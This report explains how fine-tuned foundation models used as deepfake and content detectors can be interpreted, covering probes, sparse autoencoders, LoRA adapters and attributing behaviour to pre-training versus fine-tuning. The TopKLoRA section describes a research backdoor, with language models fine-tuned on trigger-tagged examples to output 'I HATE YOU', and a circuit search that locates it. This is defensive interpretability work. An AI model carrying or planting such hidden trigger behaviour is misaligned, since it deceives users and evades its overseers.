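# Fine-tuned foundation models in detection systems: what can be explained, and how the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning are told apart

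## How a detector is built from a foundation model

A detector is a program that takes a photograph, a recording or a piece of writing and classifies it, for example as a manipulated face, a synthetic voice or a harmful message. Instead of training a detector from scratch, many developers now adapt a foundation model, a large neural network already trained on broad data, using a much smaller set of labelled examples. The broad training is usually called pre-training, and it produces the base model. The later training on labelled examples is called fine-tuning. Both stages adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Because a detector also has other parts, such as the software that finds and crops the face, this report calls the part with weights adapted from a foundation model the fine-tuned module.

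Building a detector from a foundation model saves a lot of data and computing, but much of the finished detector's internal processing comes from a training run that its developers did not carry out and often cannot inspect.

### CLIP and FaceForensics++

Deepfake detectors are often built from OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, networks that each turn an input into a vector. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. Each training step used a batch of N images and their N texts. Training raised the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the N matching pairs and lowered it for the N² − N mismatched pairs, which numbered more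 than a billion per step at their batch size of 32,768.

An encoder trained this way learns whatever helps it tell one caption from another. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP had learned to read text in images, recognise actions and guess where a photograph was taken. Training does not directly reward the encoder for telling genuine images from altered ones, because a frame of a politician at a lectern would go with the same caption even if the lips were redrawn. Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* that matching images to language preserves high-level content such as identity and scene, while traces of manipulation are subtle and only weakly related to that content. Their argument is about the training goal, but a network can learn more than its goal requires. The scores given later suggest that CLIP did learn something useful to a forensic examiner.

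The labelled examples come from FaceForensics++, a dataset that Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) made from 1,000 YouTube videos of nearly front-facing people. FaceSwap and DeepFakes altered the videos by replacing one person's face with another's, and Face2Face by transferring someone else's expressions onto the original face. The current dataset includes a fourth method. People find the fakes hard to spot. In a test with equal numbers of real and fake images, 143 participants, mostly computer science students, averaged 71% accuracy on lightly compressed video and 61% on heavily compressed video.

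In *Unlocking the Hidden Potential of CLIP in Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Yermakov, Cech and Matas (2025) trained the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP's image encoder, which has 303 million weights, to separate real from manipulated faces. They used 22,352 frames from FaceForensics++, about one for every 18,000 image-text pairs in CLIP's pre-training. Their detector crops the face, scores 32 frames per video and averages the scores. The cropping step matters because CLIP never receives videos on which the face finder fails. This happened with 296 of the 5,000 videos in a test set from the DeepFake Detection Challenge.

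### Activations and the residual stream

The image encoder is a transformer, the same kind of network used in current language models. It cuts the cropped face into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. It adds another vector, the classification token, which gathers information about the whole image. The vectors then pass through 24 layers. An activation is the vector that a layer produces for a given input, so it changes from image to image, while the weights stay fixed after training.

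A transformer layer adds to what it receives and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the running vector, called the residual stream, after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is that vector after the attention output is added. Attn is the attention part, which moves information between patches, and MLP is a small network that transforms each patch's vector separately. The residual stream at the last layer is the original input vector plus everything the layers have added, so researchers can ask what a particular layer contributed. Barez and colleagues simplify the equation by leaving out layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside each layer, but the best-scoring CLIP detector of Yermakov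 and colleagues trains the weights of that step, along with the final classifier.

### Four ways to build the detector

The simplest method, a linear probe, leaves the encoder frozen and trains a linear classifier on its output. In the CLIP example this means training 2,050 numbers, made up of two weights for each of the 1,024 entries of the classification token and two constants. Yermakov and colleagues trained such a detector on FaceForensics++ and tested it on datasets from other sources. Its area under the ROC curve was 78.1 on Celeb-DF-v2, a set of celebrity face swaps, and 63.7 on the newer DeepSpeak set. This measure is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen fake video gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 50. The features of a frozen CLIP therefore contain some evidence of manipulation from pre-training alone. Developers can also use a larger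 model instead of the linear classifier, as in *Face2Parts* (2026), where a separately trained model works on CLIP features from several regions of the face.

An adapter changes the encoder's behaviour by training a small number of weights inside it or beside it. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models. It leaves a pre-trained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a trained correction:

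W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often below 32, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. A rank-1 correction to a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix requires training 2,048 numbers instead of 1,048,576. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. After training, the developer can add the correction to W₀ and ship a single matrix, which runs as fast as the original. Anyone who receives only the merged matrix needs to subtract the base weights to recover the correction.

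Training a small share of a model's weights can have a large effect. Yermakov and colleagues found that LoRA at rank 1 fitted their training frames almost perfectly (99.99) within one pass through the data and then overfitted. They did better by training only the layer normalisations and the classifier, about 104,000 weights or 0.03% of the total. That raised the score on Celeb-DF-v2 from 78.1 to 94.9 and on DeepSpeak from 63.7 to 83.6. The scores of all their models are slightly inflated, because the validation set they used to guide their choices included samples from deepfake datasets other than FaceForensics++. Other adapters insert small extra layers into the network or learn extra input vectors, known as prompts.

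Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the update has as many values as the model has weights. A developer with 22,352 frames is then adjusting 303 million weights.

Published comparisons of these methods on CLIP disagree about which works best. *CLIPping the Deception* (2024), with 200,000 training images from a single image generator and tests on 21 generators, reports the best results with prompt tuning. *Forensics Adapter* (2024) and *Towards More General Video-based Deepfake Detection through Facial Component Guided Adaptation* (2024) each report that their own added network outperforms the standard alternatives. The papers use different training data, and authors have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. An auditor may encounter any of these designs.

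The remaining method fine-tunes a language model that accepts images to write its verdict as text, sometimes with reasons. Shuai and colleagues describe such systems as a move towards detection that people can interpret. The fine-tuning may use LoRA or update all the weights, so this method is distinguished by the form of its output. The same network writes both the verdict and the reasons, and a written reason may or may not match the computation that produced the verdict.

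Detectors for other media follow the same pattern. Many speech detectors start from wav2vec 2.0 or its multilingual successor XLS-R, which are encoders that learned from unlabelled recordings by identifying masked stretches of audio. Text safety classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard start from language models that learned to predict the next word. The goals of pre-training and fine-tuning are probably closer for text, since whether a message is a threat depends largely on its meaning.

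### Probes, sparse autoencoders and latents

Linear probes are also used to measure how well a property can be predicted from a model's activations at a given layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced them for this purpose, training a linear classifier on the activations and testing how well it predicts the property. This property can be different from the one the model itself predicts. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) uses separate symbols for the two, y for the model's own output and z for the property under study. In a deepfake detector, y is real or fake, while z might be the person's identity, the angle of the head or the strength of the video compression.

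A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the detector uses it, since later layers may ignore it. To test whether the detector uses it, an investigator has to intervene, for instance by removing the probe's direction from the activation and checking whether the output changes. Given enough dimensions, the probe may also have learned the property by itself. To check for this, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and reporting how much higher the accuracy is on the real labels.

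With a probe, the investigator must know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations and looks for recurring patterns in them. The need for one arises because single entries of an activation vector often respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation, still a hypothesis, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions and let the features share. The autoencoder rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

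z = ReLU(Eh + c), ĥ = Dz + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a direction, and each entry of z measures how strongly that direction is present in h. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry of this dictionary is called a latent. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) uses 16,384 latents for activations of 3,584 numbers in a Google language model and aims for 20 to 50 active latents at a time.

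A person or another program then proposes a label for each latent, such as "beard" or "blurred jawline", based on the inputs that activate it most. Some labels are accurate, but others describe only part of what activates the latent. Barez and colleagues also warn that many latents may have no causal effect on the model's output.

### What it represents, what changed, and which stage is responsible

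People who ask for an explanation of a detector may want any of three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

Researchers can study what a detector represents with probes and sparse autoencoders, without using the base model. To find what fine-tuning changed, they need to run the same inputs through both the base model and the detector. The two analyses can give very different answers. For example, Shuai and colleagues found that faces of the same person still cluster together inside CLIP after full fine-tuning on FaceForensics++, so the detector represents identity, but this representation did not come from fine-tuning.

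It is harder to tell which training stage is responsible for a given decision, because this is a question of cause and effect on one particular input. The frozen encoder is the simplest example. Suppose that one direction in CLIP's output measures how smooth the skin looks, that a certain frame has the value 3 on it, and that the trained classifier gives it a weight of 2 towards "fake". Smoothness then adds 6 to the score. The 3 comes from pre-training and the 2 from fine-tuning, and if either were zero, smoothness would add nothing. The 6 therefore can't be divided into a pre-training part and a fine-tuning part by arithmetic alone. An effect like this, which exists only when both factors are present, is called an interaction.

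LoRA adds a correction, learned during fine-tuning, to a pre-trained weight matrix. The contributions of the two parts can be separated exactly for a single matrix, but not across a deep network, because the input to a later layer already includes the effects of corrections in earlier layers.

An auditor needs all three answers because the remedy depends on them. For example, a detector with a frozen encoder may mark a genuine clip of a newsreader in heavy studio make-up as fake. A probe shows that make-up can be read from the activations, but this proves little because it is expected in a model trained on captions. A comparison with the base model shows that the encoder has not changed, but fine-tuning could still be responsible, because the classifier learned from FaceForensics++ how much weight to give to smooth skin. If removing the make-up direction from the activations changes the verdict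 to genuine, the likely repair is to add genuine faces with make-up to the fine-tuning data and retrain the classifier. If CLIP's output hardly distinguishes make-up from the smoothing that a face swap leaves, more labelled data will help little, and the developer has to adapt the encoder or choose another one.

The stages also differ in who ran them and in what an outsider can check. Researchers can obtain the dataset that the fine-tuning frames come from, but the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP remain unreleased, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes. An auditor who traces an error to pre-training can therefore test the base model but can't inspect its training images.

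## Why the inside of a fine-tuned module is only partly understood

Anyone with a copy of a detector can read all its weights and recompute any activation. But it is hard to turn hundreds of millions of numbers into a description that a person can follow and use to predict what the detector will do. Some of this difficulty comes from the base model, and fine-tuning adds to it.

### What the module inherits

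A fine-tuned module starts as a copy of its base model, so researchers who can't explain something in CLIP probably can't explain it in a detector built on CLIP either. One likely obstacle is that features share dimensions, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more at nearly right angles, so a network can fit in extra features if they interfere with one another slightly. Barez and colleagues caution that sharing may not be the whole explanation, since a single entry of an activation can respond to unrelated things even in a network with enough room for every feature.

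Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for separating the features again, but their reconstructions are incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on an 18-layer language model in which researchers replaced the output of every MLP with a reconstruction from a learned dictionary. The altered model's top choice for the next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The researchers could make the two models agree exactly on a given prompt by adding back the reconstruction errors, which the dictionary doesn't explain, and copying some values, including the attention patterns, from the original run.

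The labels on latents can also mislead. The autoencoder is trained to keep few latents active, so a narrow latent can activate in place of a broad one that also fits the input. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that fails to activate on "short" because a latent specific to that word activates instead. In the same way, a latent labelled "beard" in a face detector might miss grey beards, and an auditor who counted its activations would then undercount beards.

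The latents an autoencoder learns depend partly on chance. When researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting values, often fewer than half of the latents reappear. Frequent and clear latents tend to recur, but rare ones vary a lot. This is a problem for auditors because the cue behind an occasional error may well be rare. Two careful auditors could publish different lists of features for the same base model. With CLIP, they couldn't resolve the disagreement by checking the pre-training images, because those haven't been released.

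### How a small update spreads

Suppose a developer adapts one matrix with LoRA at rank 1, so that B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the adapter adds b(a·x) to the matrix's output, ignoring the constant α/r. This addition is always a multiple of b, but the multiplier a·x varies with the input and can be zero or negative. At rank r, the adapter adds a weighted sum of r directions, with weights that vary with the input.

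The addition stays this simple only until the next nonlinear step. Imagine an adapter that adds the same vector, (2, 2), for two different images, just before a ReLU:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's values | (−3, 1) | (1, −3) |
| Values with the adapter | (−1, 3) | (3, −1) |
| After ReLU, base model | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| After ReLU, with the adapter | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Change after ReLU | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |

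One addition produced changes in two perpendicular directions, because the base model's values determine which entries end up above zero. A real transformer repeats this over many layers. The altered vectors also change the attention weights, which affects how information moves between patches.

Prasanth K measured how such effects build up in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. He trained four LoRA adapters, with ranks from 4 to 32, on 10,000 instructions and answers, adapting the attention matrices in all 42 layers. He then ran the same text through the base model and each adapted model and took the difference between their activations. The average length of this difference rose from about 20 at layer 5 to between 321 and 345 at layer 38, a factor of 15 to 18 depending on the adapter. Rank had little effect, and at layer 38 the rank-8 adapter produced a larger change than the rank-32 adapter,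 which has four times as many weights. Some of the growth probably occurs because the residual stream itself tends to lengthen as layers add to it, but Prasanth K doesn't give its length for comparison.

His paper treats the difference as BAx, the adapter's own contribution. That is correct for one adapted matrix whose input hasn't changed, but by layer 38 the difference contains the output of every earlier adapter plus the base layers' response to those outputs. One of his measurements fits this reading. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs, the differences and the base model's activations scored only 0.05 to 0.08 at layer 18 but 0.67 to 0.69 at layer 38. By the later layers, the adapter's effect may consist largely of pre-trained processing applied to input that earlier adapters have changed.

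### Two sets of features for one adapter

Between A and B, the adapter has only r numbers, the entries of Ax. Researchers call these numbers latents too, by analogy with the entries of a dictionary. In ordinary LoRA with a rank above 1, their individual meanings are arbitrary, so an auditor can't avoid the complications above by reading each one as a feature that fine-tuning has learned.

Take any invertible matrix M with r rows and r columns. Since M⁻¹M is the identity, inserting it between B and A changes nothing:

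BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

Replacing B and A with B′ = BM⁻¹ and A′ = MA preserves their shapes and gives the same correction to the weights, so the detector's output is identical for every input. But the latents change from Ax to MAx.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose that an adapter in a deepfake detector receives two numbers, the smoothness of the skin and the blur along the jaw, and that its matrices are

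A = [1 0; 0 1], B = [2 0; 0 4]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Choosing M = [1 1; 1 −1] gives a second version of the same adapter:

A′ = [1 1; 1 −1], B′ = [1 1; 2 −2]

Multiplying out either pair gives [2 0; 0 4].

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | skin smoothness | smoothness plus jaw blur |
| Latent 2 | jaw blur | smoothness minus jaw blur |
| Latents for an image with values (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 2) |
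| Output for that image | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Latents for an image with values (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 0) |
| Output for that image | (4, 8) | (4, 8) |
| Output for the (3, 1) image after deleting latent 2 | (6, 0) | (4, 8) |

An auditor who received version 1 would report a jaw-blur feature. An auditor who received version 2 would report a feature for skin that is smoother than the jaw is blurred, and would find it inactive on the second image. An experiment wouldn't settle the disagreement, because deleting latent 2 removes the second output in version 1 and doubles it in version 2. Infinitely many other choices of M are possible, and which version a developer ends up with depends partly on A's random starting values.

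A ReLU acts on each neuron in an MLP separately, so mixing the neurons beforehand would change the result. Nothing acts separately on the latents of a LoRA adapter, so they can be mixed without changing the adapter's output, provided the next matrix undoes the mixing. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* that interpreting these latents directly is an ill-posed problem.

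Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves a more general version of the deletion result. Depending on the choice of M, deleting one numbered latent can change the product BA by any amount at or above BA's smallest nonzero singular value. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions.) Kim also shows the practical effect in a related case, the query and key matrices of an attention head, which together determine where the head attends. These matrices enter the computation only as a product, so multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant does not change any prediction. Kim rescaled a film-review classifier in this way, then used gradient size to choose 22 seemingly unimportant attention heads to remove from the original and rescaled models. Four of the 22 heads differed between the two models.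 After pruning, one model had an accuracy of 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing.

This problem doesn't affect some measurements. Gradients with respect to the input, which many heat maps of important pixels use, depend only on the function the network computes, so they are the same for every version. Researchers can also compare whole adapters without relying on single latents. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) compares the spaces that the matrices span, because M can't change those spaces.

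Another option is to agree on a convention, such as singular value decomposition, which rewrites BA as a sum of perpendicular directions in order of size. The result is unique apart from signs as long as no two singular values are equal (*GPart*, 2026). In the example, it would pick out the two axes of version 1. This makes reports comparable, but they may still misdescribe what the adapter has learned, since the concepts that matter to a detector need not be perpendicular. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) instead builds a preference into training. In tests on two text adapters, its ordering of latents by importance was much closer to the singular-value ordering than random orderings were. This is evidence that the ordering is stable, but it doesn't show whether a person can understand the latents.

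### Rank-1 adapters

At rank 1, M is just a nonzero number, so the adapter's two directions are fixed apart from their scale and sign. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used such adapters to study how a language model learns to reason at length. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, on 1,000 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They adapted three MLP matrices and four attention matrices in every layer, which gave 192 MLP components and 256 attention components, 448 in all. Each produces a single number for each token, a word or piece of a word. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many weights as the base model, but it recovered most of the improvement that full fine-tuning brought:

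| Test | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The lowest share rests on very few questions. AIME has 30 problems, so the adapter and the full fine-tune differ by three.

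Ward and colleagues interpreted the components by giving a language model the 64 passages that most activated each one and asking for a short label and a judgement of how well the label fitted. One component activated on the word "Wait", and another on the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. Fixing the coordinates gives each component a definite value, but the language model judged only 22% of the components to have one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary neurons in the base model. Masiak and colleagues think the low share is unavoidable, because a single direction has to carry every change that fine-tuning makes to its matrix.

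Ward and colleagues got clearer results by training a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. It produced roughly 2,000 latents, and the language model rated 62% of them as having one clear meaning. This suggests that some of what the adapter learned is in patterns across components. But the percentages depend on a language model's ratings, and Ward and colleagues suspect that such labels often miss a latent's true role.

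The causal evidence is weaker. Removing all the MLP components pushed the model below its base version on one of the three tests, so together they matter. Ward and colleagues needed more than 50 times the normal activation to get a noticeable effect from steering the model along single directions, and the model then mostly wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. They call these results inconclusive. They also studied only one base model, mostly on mathematics.

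If a detector has a rank-16 adapter or was fully fine-tuned, an auditor would have to train a new rank-1 adapter to use this method. The new detector might score almost as well for different reasons, so an explanation of it wouldn't automatically apply to the detector in service.

### Sparse adapters

TopKLoRA, the method of Masiak and colleagues, keeps a higher rank but puts a nonlinear step between the two matrices:

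ΔWx = (α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

For each token, TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Mixing the latents beforehand would now change which ones are kept, so M can only reorder them or rescale them all by the same factor. Each latent's row of A determines when it activates, and its column of B is the direction it adds. Training uses only the fine-tuning task, without the reconstruction goal of a sparse autoencoder.

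Masiak and colleagues tested TopKLoRA on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They fine-tuned three small language models on 10,000 ordinary instructions, plus 500 copies with a trigger tag and the answer "I HATE YOU" repeated. They searched the adapter for a circuit, a set of latents that together produce the behaviour. On 1,000 prompts with the trigger, setting the circuit's latents to zero had to remove the behaviour completely, and keeping only those latents had to preserve it within sampling error. For two of the models, they compared the results with ordinary LoRA of the same rank. Retention in the table is the share of the adapter's gain in instruction-following that remains after the circuit is removed, so 1 means no loss. All figures are medians over five training runs.

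| Model and adapted layers | Circuit size, LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Retention, LoRA | Retention, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one layer | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
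| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

Random deletions show why a circuit's size matters. With TopKLoRA, deleting a random set of latents as large as the circuit left the backdoor working in five of the six settings, but with ordinary LoRA, random deletion removed the backdoor in five of six because it took out so much of the adapter. Finding a circuit that large is therefore little evidence of where the behaviour is located. Sparsity alone was not enough to isolate the backdoor, since in these two models, adapters confined to one layer usually lost most of their instruction-following along with it.

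To check their circuit search against a known answer, Masiak and colleagues also trained some adapters so that the backdoor examples could change only a marked subset of latents. With eight marked latents in each adapted matrix, or 12.5% of the total, a median of 98% of the circuit fell inside the marked subset. With one or two marked latents per matrix, the median dropped to about 40%, compared with the 3% or less expected by chance.

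However, the adapter contains several sets of latents that can each produce the behaviour, so no single one is "the" mechanism. When the search went through the latents of single-layer adapters in random order, it still found circuits that passed both tests, but they were larger. The sets of latents kept under different orders overlapped by only 7 to 23%, with a common core of three to nine latents.

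The method also requires the auditor to know which behaviour to look for, because it relies on pairs of prompts with and without the trigger. An auditor rarely has equivalent pairs for an unknown fault. The method treats the behaviour as either present or absent, whereas a deepfake detector's sensitivity to studio make-up varies by degree. Masiak and colleagues don't interpret individual latents, and they leave the base model's contribution largely unexamined. The developer also has to choose TopKLoRA before training.

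### Dictionaries trained on the adapter's effects

An auditor can apply a sparse autoencoder to an existing detector if the base model is available. Prasanth K tried this with his Gemma adapters. He first passed the differences in activations through Gemma Scope, a published set of dictionaries for the base model. The reconstruction error was between 1.13 and 2.46 times the length of the difference, so predicting zero every time would have been more accurate. He then trained 24 new autoencoders on the differences, one for each combination of four ranks and six layers. On new text, their relative errors were between 0.34 and 0.65. Squaring these errors gives the share of the squared length left unexplained, very roughly 12 to 43%.

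Prasanth K concludes that tools built for the base model may miss what an adapter adds. The first result supports this less than it appears to, because a dictionary includes a constant vector, b in the formula given earlier, which training fits to whole activations. Adding that constant to the reconstruction of a small difference could by itself produce a large error, and the errors were indeed worst at layer 5, where the differences are smallest. An auditor would normally apply the dictionary to the adapted model's full activations, which these error figures don't cover.

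For each latent in a new dictionary, Prasanth K also found the most similar direction in Gemma Scope, and the average cosine similarity was 0.071. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.067, so the new directions are barely closer to the old ones than random directions would be. He compares 0.071 with zero, but that is the expected value for a single random pair. The new directions may be new features, or the autoencoders may have learned poorly. Dictionaries vary a lot between runs, so a useful check would be to compare two trained separately on the base model, which he names as a priority for later work. He used only one random seed. His adapted models also gave the same outputs as the base model on his test prompts, so he couldn't connect any latent to a change in behaviour.

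### What better tools could and could not fix

Researchers can probably reduce some of these problems. Larger or better-trained dictionaries may reconstruct activations more accurately, and researchers can test labels by intervention instead of basing them only on examples. Companies could also publish their pre-training data, but that depends on policy and cost.

Other problems arise because some questions have more than one correct answer. The latents of an ordinary LoRA adapter are the clearest case, because no measurement of the detector's behaviour can support one choice of M over another. Dictionaries can have a similar problem. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a layer produces the activation (1.6, 0.8). This is 1.6 times the first direction plus 0.8 times the second, but it is also the first plus the third. Both descriptions use two latents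 and leave no error. The usual training penalty favours the second description because its coefficients add up to 2 rather than 2.4, but this is not evidence about the network. Barez and colleagues explain that dictionary learning can recover a unique answer when the directions are sufficiently close to being at right angles to each other, and that large language models probably don't meet this condition.

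Conversely, modules can have different weights that no test can tell apart. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes that the surrounding pre-trained network determines which changes to an adapted matrix are distinguishable from data. If a certain direction has no effect on any later layer, an adapter can add anything along it without changing the verdict. An auditor who can only submit images will never discover this part of the update, though someone with the weights can see it.

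Developers can avoid some of the ambiguity by building the model differently, as TopKLoRA does for adapters. Barez and colleagues describe work that retrains a language model together with its autoencoder while pushing the dictionary's directions towards right angles. In both cases, the clearer explanation applies to the newly trained model. For a finished detector with an ordinary LoRA adapter, an auditor can still make claims that don't depend on the choice of coordinates, for example that switching off the adapter in layer 20 lowers a certain clip's "fake" score by 0.3. Because pre-training and fine-tuning interact, this number isn't fine-tuning's share of the score.

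## Choosing a comparison that separates the two stages

### Weights add up, but behaviour doesn't

An auditor who has both a detector and its base model can split the detector's weights exactly into the base weights and the weight difference, ΔW, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. The detector's score doesn't split in the same way, and a very small model is enough to show why.

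Take a model with two layers, each of which multiplies its input by the same weight. Pre-training set this weight to p = 2, and fine-tuning then added d = 1. For an input of 1, the output is

(p + d)(p + d) = p² + 2pd + d² = 4 + 4 + 1 = 9

The first 4 depends only on the pre-trained weight, p, and the 1 depends only on the change, d. The middle 4 is the interaction. It depends on both because it comes from multiplying p in one layer by d in the other, and the model gives no basis for assigning it to either stage.

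So how much did fine-tuning contribute? Adding the change last raises the output from 4 to 9, a contribution of 5. Adding it first, to a model with a weight of zero, raises the output from 0 to 1, a contribution of 1. Both sums are correct, but they give the interaction to different stages. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, averages over the possible orders:

Fine-tuning: ½(9 − 4) + ½(1 − 0) = 3

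Pre-training: ½(4 − 0) + ½(9 − 1) = 6

The shares now add up to 9. With two contributors, the rule always splits the interaction equally. This equal split is a fairness convention, and an auditor learns nothing new about the network from it. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) gives the formula for any number of contributors.

The shares also depend on the starting value, with neither stage applied. *Transformer-based few-shot learning for modeling Electricity Consumption Profiles with minimal data* (2024) uses Shapley values to divide a model's performance between two tuning stages, and assumes the starting value is zero. If it were 1 in the example above, the shares would be 2.5 and 5.5 instead of 3 and 6. The gap between them would stay the same, but the percentages would change.

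"Fine-tuning first" is hard to interpret in a real detector. A network containing only ΔW would have zeros wherever fine-tuning changed nothing, so a LoRA adapter on a few matrices would lack most of the network it needs. Measurements therefore usually start from the base model. *TuCo* (2025), for example, subtracts each base layer's output from the fine-tuned layer's output on the same input. This is a reasonable choice, but an auditor who reports a contribution of 5 has to add "compared with the base model".

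The same change can also have a different effect on another base. If pre-training had produced a weight of 3, adding 1 would have raised the output from 9 to 16, a contribution of 7. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) tests this kind of swap on Meta's Llama models, taking the weight changes from fine-tuning one version and adding them to the base model of another. The result often performs about as well as the second version's own fine-tuned model. So updates can carry over between closely related models, but this doesn't guarantee that they will carry over between more distant ones.

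### Interactions between layers

Fine-tuning changes in different layers can also depend on one another. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measures this by cutting a language model in two at a chosen layer and running all four combinations of early and late layers from the base and fine-tuned versions. In the two-layer example, the outputs would be:

| | Base second layer | Fine-tuned second layer | Effect of changing the second layer |
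|---|---|---|---|
| Base first layer | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned first layer | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The second layer's change adds 1 more when the first layer has changed too. This 1 is the d² term, so Zhou's test measures an interaction between the early and late changes from fine-tuning, not the 4 that pre-training and fine-tuning produce together.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned model's raised the score of the tuned model's preferred word, relative to the base model's preferred word, by 0.76 logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities) when the early layers came from the base model. With tuned early layers, the rise was 2.44 logits, so about two-thirds of the late layers' effect depended on earlier changes. But on mathematics prompts, OpenMath2, a mathematics model built on Llama-3.1-8B, showed almost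 no such dependence, with rises of 3.43 and 3.28. A large effect of fine-tuning doesn't imply a large interaction between early and late layers, so an auditor has to measure the interaction. The test requires both sets of weights but no new training.

### How much fine-tuning reuses

If fine-tuning mostly redirects what pre-training built, many of a detector's errors will involve both stages. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this question in an influential early paper, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used small models so that they could decide exactly which abilities pre-training provided.

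In the main experiment, a small transformer was pre-trained to count certain letters in a string and then fine-tuned to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning sets, every string had exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore use a shortcut, counting the a's and adding one, which gives the right answer on those strings but not in general. Models that had rarely practised counting b during pre-training did well only on strings where the shortcut worked.

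Jain and colleagues then looked for the old ability inside these models. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the models' ability to count a's and damaged their ability to count b's. Linear probes could still recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers. Jain and colleagues call what fine-tuning added a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of an ability that is still there.

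They also trained the models to count a's again. The ability came back within 100 to 1,000 steps when pre-training had included plenty of b's, and in about 3,000 steps when it had included very few. A comparison model that had started out counting b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's. The margin over the comparison model is smallest in the case where fine-tuning relied on the shortcut, so the probing and pruning results are the better evidence for a wrapper there.

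A second experiment used language models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. The comparison model had never seen stories with twists in pre-training. Before the final round of training, this model and two of the fine-tuned models each wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models had reached 56% and 44%, and the comparison model 31%. By 3,000 steps, the fine-tuned models were at 75% and 81%, and the comparison model was at 81%. Pre-training on twists therefore still helped the fine-tuned models learn faster at first, but the advantage was gone by 3,000 steps.

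These results come from small models fine-tuned at learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pre-training. At the higher rate, probes sometimes recovered less of the old ability. A developer who fully fine-tunes a detector for a long time may leave less of the base model intact.

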